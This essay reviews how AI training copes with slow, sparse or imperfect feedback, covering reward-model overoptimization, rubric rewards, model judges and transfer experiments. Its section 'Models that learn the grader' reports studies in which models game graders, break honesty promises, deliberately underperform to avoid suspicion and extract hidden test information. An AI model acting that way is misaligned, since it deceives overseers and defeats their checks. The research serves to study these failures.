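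The strongest objection to the long case is that models don't have to learn everything from slow feedback. Pretraining gives them a score at every token, and they may learn most of what they need there. Cotra makes this point too, and several researchers told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the training compute. The compute needed then depends on the average horizon over all samples. Suppose a model learns from one-minute samples, except for one in 100,000 that takes 30 days. The average horizon is then 86 seconds, which raises the compute by only 43%. If one sample in a hundred takes 30 days, the compute rises more than 400-fold.

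Nobody knows what that fraction is. Cotra also tried a version in which a share q of the samples has the shortest horizon, the same share of the remainder has a horizon ten times longer, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. Her best evidence for a small fraction is OpenAI's bot for the computer game Dota. A match takes about 20 minutes, but the bot trained with a horizon of about two minutes. It beat strong human players largely through fast, precise fighting, which made up for mediocre overall strategy. The result is therefore encouraging for building useful systems, but much less so for building good strategists.

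The formula also leaves out waiting time. Cotra notes that a model with a long horizon would have to train much faster than real time, with people taking part in only a tiny fraction of its training. For company strategy, computation might not be the main constraint, because a model can write a memo in minutes and then needs no computation until the results come in. But even if only one sample in 100,000 were a long episode, the video-game example would require about 650,000 of them. Developers could collect that many month-long episodes in a simulator, but not that many five-year company histories that each began with a memo from the model.

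### Sparse feedback

A model that has to work for a long time before it gets a score also learns little from each score. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If attempts succeed with probability p, the average information in a result is:

I(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

Learning whether an attempt succeeded gives an average of 1 bit of information when half the attempts succeed, 0.47 bits when one in ten does, 0.08 when one in a hundred does and 0.011 when one in 1,000 does. At that last rate, a success gives about 10 bits, but each failure gives only about 0.0014 because failure was expected.

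Pretraining provides much more information. If a model gives the actual next token a probability of one in four, that token carries 2 bits. At an average of 2 bits per token, 10,000 tokens of text carry 20,000 bits. An attempt at a hard problem that runs to 10,000 tokens carries at most 1 bit, or 0.011 bits if the model succeeds once in 1,000 tries. In these invented cases, pretraining provides between 20,000 and about 1.8 million times as much information. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that the move to reinforcement learning cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

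These figures are upper limits on how much a model learns, and some bits are more useful than others. Much of the information in text is about wording, names and formatting, while the single bit from a test suite shows whether the program works, which is what the developer cares about.

If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much computation per bit of information, progress would take more computation but wouldn't stall, because each further tenfold increase in computation would still bring the same gain. Returns get worse only if the information per unit of computation keeps falling during training. It falls when developers move to longer tasks. A model that works through a million tokens before it gets a pass or a fail receives a hundredth as much information per token as one that works through 10,000.

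There is some evidence that reinforcement learning gives poor returns on added computation. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's published benchmark results for its reasoning models to estimate that letting a model think 100 times longer improved results as much as 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Ord argues that companies could afford such large increases in reinforcement learning only because they started from a very low base, and that such increases will soon be impractical. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on scaling reinforcement learning is thin, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. Both points seem right, and a trend estimated from one company's published charts is weak support for Ord's forecast.

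Developers can also get more information from each attempt by scoring its steps, as in process supervision. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that an outcome-only reward is zero at every step except the last. In the debate experiment that 12 models tried to reproduce, separate marks for the 14 requirements could carry up to 14 bits instead of one. Marks carry that much only if they are hard to predict, and they help only if they are right. An executive's marks on 14 points of a strategy memo mostly reflect the executive's opinion of the memo.

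Starting with easier tasks and working up also helps. A problem that a model solves half the time yields almost 90 times as much information per attempt as one it solves once in 1,000 attempts. Such a progression is easy to arrange in mathematics, which has problems at every level of difficulty. It is harder to say what an easy version of a five-year strategy would be, and a simpler task, such as running a lemonade stand, may teach the wrong lessons.

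A pretrained model may not need many bits, which is the reply most compatible with I(p). Picking one approach out of 1,000 that the model already knows takes about 10 bits, and one out of a million takes about 20. If pretraining has already taught a model how good strategists think, reinforcement learning may only have to bring that out, but a few bits won't be enough if the model has to learn something that isn't in the pretraining text.

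Luck reduces the information further. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all strategies are good, and that companies succeed 55% of the time with a good strategy and 45% with a bad one. One company's result then provides about 0.007 bits of information about whether its strategy was good. Getting a single bit requires results from about 140 companies, and each result takes five years.

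### Imperfect feedback

Most ways to get faster or richer feedback replace the outcome with a proxy. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being good once people target it. The amount of harm depends on the kind of error in the proxy.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 strategy memos and a grader picks the one with the highest score. Each score is the memo's true value plus an error. The value and the error are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1).

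1. The variances add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.
2. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The winning memo therefore scores about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6.
3. Value and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of a high score. The winner's true value is about 2.3.

The winner's score is twice its true value. But a memo picked at random would be worth 0 on average, and a perfect grader would have found one worth 3.24, so the flawed grader still achieves about 70% of the possible gain. Searching more memos also keeps helping. With a million memos, the winner scores about 6.9 and is worth about 3.4.

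With a worse grader, whose errors have a standard deviation of 3, the highest-scoring candidate of 1,000 scores about 10 but is worth only about 1. Averaging the scores of four graders as good as the original one raises the winner's value from 2.3 to 2.9, as long as their errors are independent. Averaging does not remove a bias that all four share, such as a preference for confident prose.

Under these assumptions, selecting on a proxy wastes effort but never does harm. That changes when the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than a normal distribution allows. Suppose a memo scores 20. If value and error are both normal, by far the most likely explanation is that each contributed 10, because two deviations of 10 are more likely than one of 20. But if the chance of a large error shrinks only with the cube of its size, an error of 20 is just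 eight times rarer than an error of 10. A true value of 10 is still almost impossible, so nearly all of the score must be error.

With errors of this kind (a Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom), the top-scoring memo out of 1,000 typically scores about 27 but has an average true value of about 0.1. The top-scoring memo out of a million typically scores about 850 but has an average true value of about 0.004, because a larger search mostly selects for larger grading errors rather than better memos.

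*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a related result for reinforcement learning. When the error is heavy-tailed, the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model may not prevent the problem. A model can gain 1,000 points of average reward by giving an answer with a mistaken score of a million once in every 1,000 attempts. This barely changes its behaviour, so the penalty is small, but the model is no better at the work. When the error is light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets true quality keep rising. The errors looked light-tailed in the reward models the paper tested.

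That is reassuring about those reward models but not about every score. A checking program with a bug can give full marks to a worthless answer, which is the kind of rare, huge error that matters here. The true values may also have a heavy tail, as returns on start-ups do, in which case a very high score is decent evidence of a very good plan. The calculations also assume that error is unrelated to value, but a model in training may learn to produce outputs that the score overrates. In training experiments, true quality has risen and then fallen as models were optimized for a learned score.

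### Checking and solving

All three calculations give more favorable results for work that is easier to check than to do. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm 83 × 97 with one multiplication. The gap grows with the size of the problem. A plan with 50 yes-or-no choices has about 10^15 versions, yet checking whether one meets a list of fixed constraints may take only a few hundred steps. Computer scientists call the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly NP.

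With a reliable checker, a developer can make a weak model useful. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, 5,000 attempts include at least one success 99% of the time, and the checker picks it out. But the checker has to be very accurate. If it wrongly passes 1% of the bad answers, it passes one good answer and about ten bad ones in every 1,000 attempts, so only 9% of the answers it accepts are right.

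Checking whether a strategy is the right one is not much easier than devising it, because both take much the same understanding.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the paper with the six-pixel experiment, proposed debate between models as a way to help a judge who lacks that understanding. The models can also debate in words. Suppose one model argues that a company should enter the Brazilian market. The other picks what it considers the weakest supporting claim, perhaps that sales there will grow by 8% a year. The first model defends that claim with three reasons, the second attacks one of them, and they continue until they disagree about something the judge can check, such as a figure in a published account.

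The judge sees only a small part of the argument. If every claim rests on ten others and the argument is six levels deep, there are a million claims at the bottom, but the judge follows a single path of six. This is enough if each model's opponent will attack any false claim, because a case with a flaw anywhere in it then loses. In the idealised mathematical version, a judge who can only check solutions to NP problems unaided could decide any problem in PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger. PSPACE includes questions such as whether a player can force a win in certain board games, where there is no short proof that a correct move is correct.

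That result depends on several assumptions. Both models have to play as well as possible and not cooperate against the judge. The judge has to decide the final small question correctly, without being swayed by the better speaker. Disputes have to break down into questions the judge can settle. The honest model also has to find the flaw in a false argument, and Barnes and Christiano questioned this assumption in 2020. A dishonest model might build an argument of 1,000 steps with one flawed step that neither model can identify. The honest model can recognize that the conclusion is false, but if it challenges a step at random, it has a one in 1,000 chance of picking the flawed one.

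Debate might work fairly well for the parts of a strategy that depend on facts and reasoning, but it can't settle how a competitor will respond in the fourth year. When an argument ends in a forecast that nobody can check, the judge must again decide which side sounds more convincing.

### When checking costs more than the work is worth

So far the cost of feedback has been a cost of training. The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, consider what happens after training, when a company has to decide whether to rely on a model's work. For each task, they compare the cost of having an AI agent do it with the cost of having a person check the result:

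cost to automate = difficulty / (computation × knowledge)

cost to check = wage × feedback delay / experience

"Difficulty" stands for how many subtle variables the right answer depends on, and it is high for business strategy. "Knowledge" includes both public knowledge and a company's private data. A company automates a task when the agent costs less than a worker's wage. It can afford to check the result when checking costs less than some budget, such as what the task is worth. This gives four kinds of work, to which they give names:

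| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Suppose an expert earns $100 an hour and has the experience to cut the effective delay to a tenth. Checking a bug fix whose tests take six minutes costs $1. Checking a strategy with a five-year delay (43,800 hours) costs $438,000. The strategy check costs $657,000 with a more experienced expert who cuts the delay to a twentieth but earns $300 an hour. Catalini and colleagues worry about this case, in which experts' pay rises faster than their experience speeds up checking.

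The formula includes the delay because whoever approves the memo remains responsible for it until the results are in five years later. Charging the full hourly wage for that period seems too high for most work, since people do other things while they wait. The formula is better for ranking tasks than for estimating their cost.

In Catalini and colleagues' model, work counts as productive only if it is both cheap to automate and affordable to check. A shortage of human judgement and oversight limits the value of this work, and the reverse is also true. If the two matter equally and human oversight stays fixed, 100 times as much checked machine work produces only ten times as much effective labour. Companies may still use agents for unchecked work, because it is cheap and the harm often falls on someone else. Catalini and colleagues expect this to produce a growing amount of output that scores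 well but is not what anybody wanted.

They measure the danger as the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. This difference can understate the danger because the two sets of tasks may not fully overlap. If agents can cheaply do 60% of tasks and people can afford to check 50%, the difference is 10%, but the share that agents can do cheaply and people can't afford to check could be anywhere from 10% to 50%.

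Using AI to check AI is the obvious way to reduce the cost, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the two systems may share blind spots. This is the case in the memo calculation where averaging four graders doesn't help. Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of human checkers to shrink, because people become experts by doing the routine work that agents are taking over. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI*, cites a fall of around 16% in employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI as an early sign. The fall fits the prediction but doesn't yet show whether there will be too few experts later.

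The model fits the early pattern of adoption, which was strongest in chat, images and short code, where people can judge the result in seconds. It doesn't provide evidence about whether scaling will stall, because its formula for automation assumes that twice as much computation halves the cost of every task, including those with results that take years to arrive. The feedback delay affects only the cost of checking. If slow feedback also makes models harder to train, as it does in Cotra's formula, long-term strategy would stay expensive to automate for longer, and less of it would end up in the runaway risk zone.

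## Experiments that train models on graders, rubrics and other imperfect measures

The harm a proxy does in training depends on the kind of errors it makes. Researchers study which kind real proxies make by training models on imperfect scores and then checking the results against a measure closer to the real goal.

If the same model judge scores outputs in both training and testing, a better test score may only mean that the trained model has adapted to that judge.

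### Optimizing against a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the best-known early experiment of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy and tracked the gold model's scores.

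They optimized the proxy score with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept rising.

They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which is larger the further the probabilities of different answers have moved from those of the original model. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gold score R:

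best-of-n: R = d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d·(α − β·ln d)

A larger α makes the gold score rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it turn down sooner. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

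Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β. Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 1 and β is 0.2. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers and gives a gain of 1.25 standard deviations. If a better reward model halves β, the peak gain doubles, but reaching it would take about 200 billion answers. With a good enough reward model, a developer who only uses best-of-n runs out of computation long before the gold score starts to fall.

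With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Beyond that, new comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones did not. Language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same distance from their original versions, so the larger model didn't exploit the proxy any sooner. The usual penalty for moving away from the original version worked like stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

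If the proxy's errors were independent of quality and normally distributed, the gold score would never fall. Gao and colleagues think it falls mostly because training leads to answers unlike any the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model will keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Collecting fresh comparisons during training should therefore help. They estimate that splitting the same distance into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, would add β·d·ln k to the final gold score, provided that α and β stay the same from round to round.

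The experiment measures the gap between a proxy and the gold model but not the gap between the gold model and what people want. Gao and colleagues also point out that their language models weren't capable enough to manipulate a grader deliberately, and that their curves may not hold for models that are.

Work in 2026 has clarified how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They derived, and then tested, the following rule for M comparisons and a KL divergence of K:

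gain ∝ √min(ln M, K)

The peak gold score followed √(ln M) closely. For the smallest reward model, ln M fitted almost equally well, while M and √M fitted much worse. The pattern held even when noise changed a third of the labels. Once K is larger than about ln M, further optimization mostly exploits the proxy's mistakes, so the rule also gives a stopping point.

Taken literally, the rule implies that going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by about 40%, and that another 500-fold increase adds about 22%. The gain keeps growing, but each further increase requires many more comparisons. If an expert needs 20 minutes to compare two strategy memos, 600 comparisons take 200 hours, and 300,000 take about 50 years of full-time work. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, and they again used the gold model in place of people, so it is not yet known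 whether the rule holds when a model is trained on human preferences.

### Rubrics for medicine and science

A reward model learns from comparisons what a good answer looks like, whereas a rubric states it. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned rubrics into a training signal at Scale AI. Their training loop has four steps:

1. A strong model reads a reference answer to a question and writes a list of criteria for that question, labelling each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
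2. The model in training, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, writes 16 answers.
3. A judge model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, scores each answer using the rubric.
4. Training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely.

In one version, the judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion (c = 1 or 0), and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

reward = Σ w·c / Σ w

One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. Its rubric has two essential criteria (weight 1 each), three important ones (0.7 each), an optional one (0.3) and a pitfall (0.9), for a total of 5.3. An answer that uses the right formula, recommends a safe dose and explains why the dose is only partial meets both essential criteria and one important one, so it scores 2.7/5.3, or 0.51. The other version, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single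 mark from 1 to 10, did better overall.

The researchers tested the medical models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Training with rubrics scored up to 31% higher than training on a judge's mark without a rubric. A smaller experiment, in which they trained on some HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others, compared more kinds of training:

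| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Judge's mark alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Adding either a reference answer or a rubric raised the score by about 8 points, and adding both raised it by 12. Model-written rubrics worked about as well as human-written ones when the model had a reference answer to draw on. A five-year strategy has no reference answer, so a developer would have to rely on people or an unaided model to write the rubric.

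The main weakness is that gpt-4o-mini graded both the training and the HealthBench test. The physicians' rubrics limit what it can reward, but an answer suited to its biases would still score well in both. Gunjal and colleagues also trained models on science questions and tested them on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions with known answers. The gain there over training on the judge's mark alone was at most 7%. Some of the improvement is therefore real, but the 31% gain on HealthBench may overstate it.

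### Model judges for fiction

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write short stories that a judge scored against a fixed rubric. The training reward climbed almost to its maximum, but after a few hundred steps the stories stopped improving relative to the original model's. The trained model also repeated phrases more, and in a few stories it inserted fragments of other languages.

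They then trained models on one criterion at a time, such as character development. The stories kept improving on that criterion for 200 steps, but their overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern using a small reward model instead of a written criterion.

Their remedy is to change the target before it starts to do harm. Training begins with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the older ones share the rest. They also base the reward on comparisons instead of absolute marks. The model writes eight stories at a time, and a frozen copy of the original model compares each pair on each criterion. A story that beats five of the other seven on a criterion earns 5/7 for it. The comparisons still produce a useful signal when all the stories would get high marks.

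A model can get better at writing stories by judging its own only if it recognizes good stories more reliably than it writes them. To test this, Motwani and colleagues had models write several stories for each prompt and choose the best one. An outside judge, GPT-5.2, preferred the chosen stories to single attempts. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was greater for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion-parameter one.

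With the changing rubric, the model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. GPT-5.2 chose its stories over the original model's 74% of the time, compared with 58% for the fixed rubric. However, as Pan and colleagues mention, model judges are known to favour their own outputs and can be influenced by the order in which answers appear. On a second benchmark, three judges from different companies chose the new stories in 59% to 69% of comparisons, but Claude 4.5 Opus gave them slightly lower rubric scores than the original model's.

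The human test is therefore the most important one. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories in random order and preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time. No person had scored any stories during training. This is good evidence that a model can use its own judgement and a list of criteria that people wrote to get better at a task that has no objective score.

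Even after training, the 4-billion-parameter model won only 28% of comparisons with the untrained 14-billion-parameter model from the same family. Results also depended on training details. When the researchers put the criteria in three other orders, win rates on the second benchmark ranged from 51% to 72%. Adding the usual penalty for moving away from the original model removed nearly all of the gain on the first benchmark.

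The method helped larger models more. After training, models with 0.6 billion parameters beat their original versions 55% of the time, and models with 14 billion did so 75% of the time. If that trend continues, scaling would make self-judging more useful. But a company's strategy is harder to judge this way than a short story. A reader can see most of what is good about a story on the page, while the quality of a strategy also depends on what competitors and customers do later, which a judge can't learn by comparing two memos.

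### The probability of a reference answer

Some questions have a known answer that people can phrase in many ways. A program that looks for the word "No" would reject "Quantum physics is not deterministic", even though both correctly answer the same question. To avoid writing a separate checker for each subject, researchers have tried using the probabilities that the model itself assigns to answers.

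Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, reward an answer if the reasoning that tends to produce it also tends to produce the reference answer. The model writes several lines of reasoning, s₁, s₂ and so on. The reward for an answer a, when the reference answer is a\*, is:

reward(a) = Σ P(a | sⱼ)·P(a\* | sⱼ) / Σ P(a | sⱼ)

Suppose the question is whether quantum physics is deterministic, the reference answer is "No", and the model has written two lines of reasoning that lead to these (invented) probabilities:

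| | "No" | "It is probabilistic" | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First line of reasoning | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Second line of reasoning | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The answer "It is probabilistic" scores (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.10)/0.40, or 0.48, which is close to the 0.53 for "No" and well above the 0.13 for "Yes". The formula gives credit for correct paraphrases without anyone having to list them.

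It can also give credit for mistakes. In one example from the training, the question was how many positive multiples of 7 below 1,000 end in the digit 3. The correct answer, 14, earned 0.75, but 13 earned 0.31 because the model often gave a high probability to 14 after reasoning that could also lead to 13. This partial credit gives a struggling model something to learn from, but it also rewards a wrong answer.

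Xiao and colleagues trained models on 50,000 university-level questions from subjects other than mathematics, then tested them on six benchmarks. Their method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score from 30.8 to 48.7, compared with 47.6 for training with handwritten checking rules, 47.7 with a separate checking model, and 46.5 with exact matching. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the advantage over handwritten rules was 0.6 points. The gains over the other methods are small, but the test grading is trustworthy because fixed rules or exact matches decided every result.

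This method still needs a known answer. Xiao and colleagues prove that the average reward equals the probability that the model gives exactly the reference answer. Training therefore pushes the model towards that answer and cannot reward a better one.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, try to loosen that constraint for tasks such as writing. They start from an earlier method whose reward, r\*, is the average probability that the model gives to each token of the reference answer after its own reasoning. That method can teach a model to copy the reference's wording. *DARL* adds a small bonus for an answer that the model considers slightly less likely than the reference. If r is the same average for the model's own answer, the reward is:

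reward = 0.99·r\* + 0.01·(r\* − r), with the bonus paid only if 0 < r\* − r ≤ r\*/10

For example, if r\* is 0.80, the model can earn the bonus with an answer whose average is at least 0.72. The range widens as the model becomes more confident in the reference answer, on the theory that a confident model understands the question well enough to answer in its own words.

The bonus raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on a writing benchmark from 67.5 to 70.9, and Llama 3.1's from 53.5 to 71.6. A critic model not used in the training graded the writing. But the version of Qwen2.5-7B that Alibaba had trained to follow instructions scored 80.7. The bonus therefore fixed a weakness of one training method, but the results still fell short of ordinary training. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that their method requires a reference answer.

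### Mathematical proofs in ordinary language

At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Both systems wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Such proofs can run to several pages and take an expert a long time to grade. A year earlier, Google DeepMind had used formal proofs, which a computer can check line by line.

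OpenAI attributed its result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation while answering. Noam Brown, one of its researchers, said the team had developed new techniques for tasks that are hard to verify. Google DeepMind said it had used new reinforcement-learning techniques with data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. It had also given its model high-quality solutions and some general advice on olympiad problems. Neither company explained in its announcement how it had scored proofs during training, so we can't tell from the results whether rubrics, model judges or something else made the difference.

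The grading was much more reliable than in most of the experiments above. The olympiad's own coordinators marked Google DeepMind's proofs, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. The problems were also new. Both companies had therefore found some way to improve their models at work that a simple program can't score. But mathematicians nearly always agree eventually on whether a proof is correct, so graders of proofs have a definite answer to find, unlike graders of a company's strategy.

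### Models that learn the grader

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, models drifted towards answers that the proxy overrated. A more capable model could instead learn what the grader rewards and aim for that directly. This is difficult to detect because, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, such a model behaves the same as one that pursues the intended goal.

Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to tell the two apart. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what a model believes about its grader and observed whether its behaviour changed too. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. In one version, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones.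 In the other, the preferences are reversed. The measure is the difference in how often the copies use double quotation marks:

gap = rate when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

A positive gap means the model favors the grader. The method sets the grader against users because a model might otherwise treat whatever the grader rewards as what users want. The researchers first checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

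They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. The results changed comparatively little during training when the documents set users against the leadership, or either of them against a fictional EU law. So later versions weren't simply more responsive to anything the documents said.

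In another test, with more serious consequences, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise. A late version of the model broke it 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time. Describing the first grader instead of the second therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and almost 70 in the late one.

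Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested, and the strength of the trend varied between tasks. The versions they studied also lacked the safety training that a released model would get. But they also found the behaviour in versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that others had trained to cheat on tests. Those versions shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The paper also cites Anthropic's report of a model that had gained access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score might look suspicious.

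When the grader is reliable, a model does little harm by learning what it rewards, because the best way to pass a complete test suite, for example, is to write a correct program. But if an executive grades the model's strategy memos, the grades could keep rising whether or not the strategies improve.

The habit of aiming at the grader can spread even if nobody rewards it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In the equation's simplest form, the average level of a trait changes in proportion to its covariance with the reward. Suppose (with invented numbers) that half of a model's attempts include a search for the grading script, and that 60% of those attempts pass, compared with 40% of the others. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.05, so searching becomes more common. If only 1% of attempts include a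 search, the covariance is about 0.002 and the habit spreads much more slowly at first, and if none do, it can't spread at all.

In a simple simulation, reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action. A trait that tended to accompany that quality still became more common, and one that tended to be absent when the quality was high became rarer. Both changes closely matched the Price equation. The simulation doesn't show how strongly any particular trait correlates with reward in a real training run.

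Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to make models more likely to aim for whatever the grader rewards, because working out what that is scores well in many environments. This is a problem for companies that train on thousands of different environments in the hope of producing general skills. Variety penalizes tricks that work in only one environment, but by the same reasoning it should favour both general problem-solving and a general habit of working out what the grader rewards.

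Finished models cheat too. Højmark and colleagues cite pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite, and METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Even rare cheating would matter in training. If a model cheated in 1% of a million attempts, training would reinforce any of those 10,000 attempts that the grader failed to catch.

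## Experiments on whether skill learned on checkable tasks carries over

Developers would have much less need for rubrics and reward models if practice on checkable tasks made a model good at everything else. According to Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, AI companies are betting that it will, and that more computation will overcome any remaining weaknesses, as it did with supposedly fundamental problems in language processing. To illustrate how much this requires, Patel writes that a model trained this way should have been able to build SpaceX if given $100 million in 2002. He asks whether companies would get such a model by raising their spending on training environments from billions of dollars to a trillion.

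Published experiments are much more modest. Researchers typically train a model with a few billion parameters on one kind of task and test it on another.

### Transfer in both directions

The results are hard to interpret if the tasks and the scoring method change at the same time. *Where and What to Reward?*, from the University of California, Riverside, separates the two. The researchers started with Qwen3-4B-Base, which Alibaba had pretrained but not taught to follow instructions. They trained copies of it with the same algorithm, giving each copy 5,000 prompts 15 times over. The prompts came from three sources:

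- competition mathematics
- web questions with known answers, mostly in science and engineering but some in business, economics and history
- chat requests with no known answer, such as recommending affordable places to stay in Hong Kong

A verifier compared the final answer with the known one for mathematics, and a small checking model did the same for the web questions. The alternative was a reward model, which has no access to the known answer.

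The researchers then tested every copy on mathematics, code, science and open-ended requests. In the two open-ended tests, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a larger model compares each answer with one from a version of GPT-4. The main results, in percent, were:

| Training prompts and score | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended) | Arena-Hard (open-ended) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
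| No further training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web questions, checking model | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Chat training improved mathematics performance almost as much as mathematics training did, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics. Mathematics training with a verifier transferred less well to chat, producing 45% of chat training's gain on AlpacaEval 2 and 71% on Arena-Hard.

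Even those figures probably overstate how much judgement carried over, because a model without instruction training often fails to give a usable answer. A quarter of the original model's Arena-Hard answers hit the length limit, compared with 3% after mathematics training. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, mathematics training raised its score on the coding test HumanEval from 32.9%, well below the smaller model's starting score, to 87.2%. The larger model surely didn't know less programming, so much of the gain must come from learning to present an answer properly. The mathematics gains look more substantial. On MATH500, the share of answers with reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20%, while formatting errors were rare from the start.

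The same study offers a cleaner test with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model that already followed instructions. Mathematics training with a verifier raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 20.8 to 23.3 and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0 to 27.2, while chat training raised them to 35.1 and 45.9. Mathematics training therefore produced 17% of chat training's gain on AlpacaEval 2 and 6% on Arena-Hard. But it also raised the model's MATH500 score by only about three points, so the model had gained little skill that could carry over.

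One weakness of the open-ended scores is that the judge may favor the same kinds of answers as the reward model. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, the chat-trained model's lead over the mathematics-trained one shrank from 31 points to 13 on AlpacaEval 2, and from 15 to 8 on Arena-Hard. The lead also remained after a correction for length and formatting. However, no person graded the test answers, and recommending a hotel is very different from writing a five-year company strategy.

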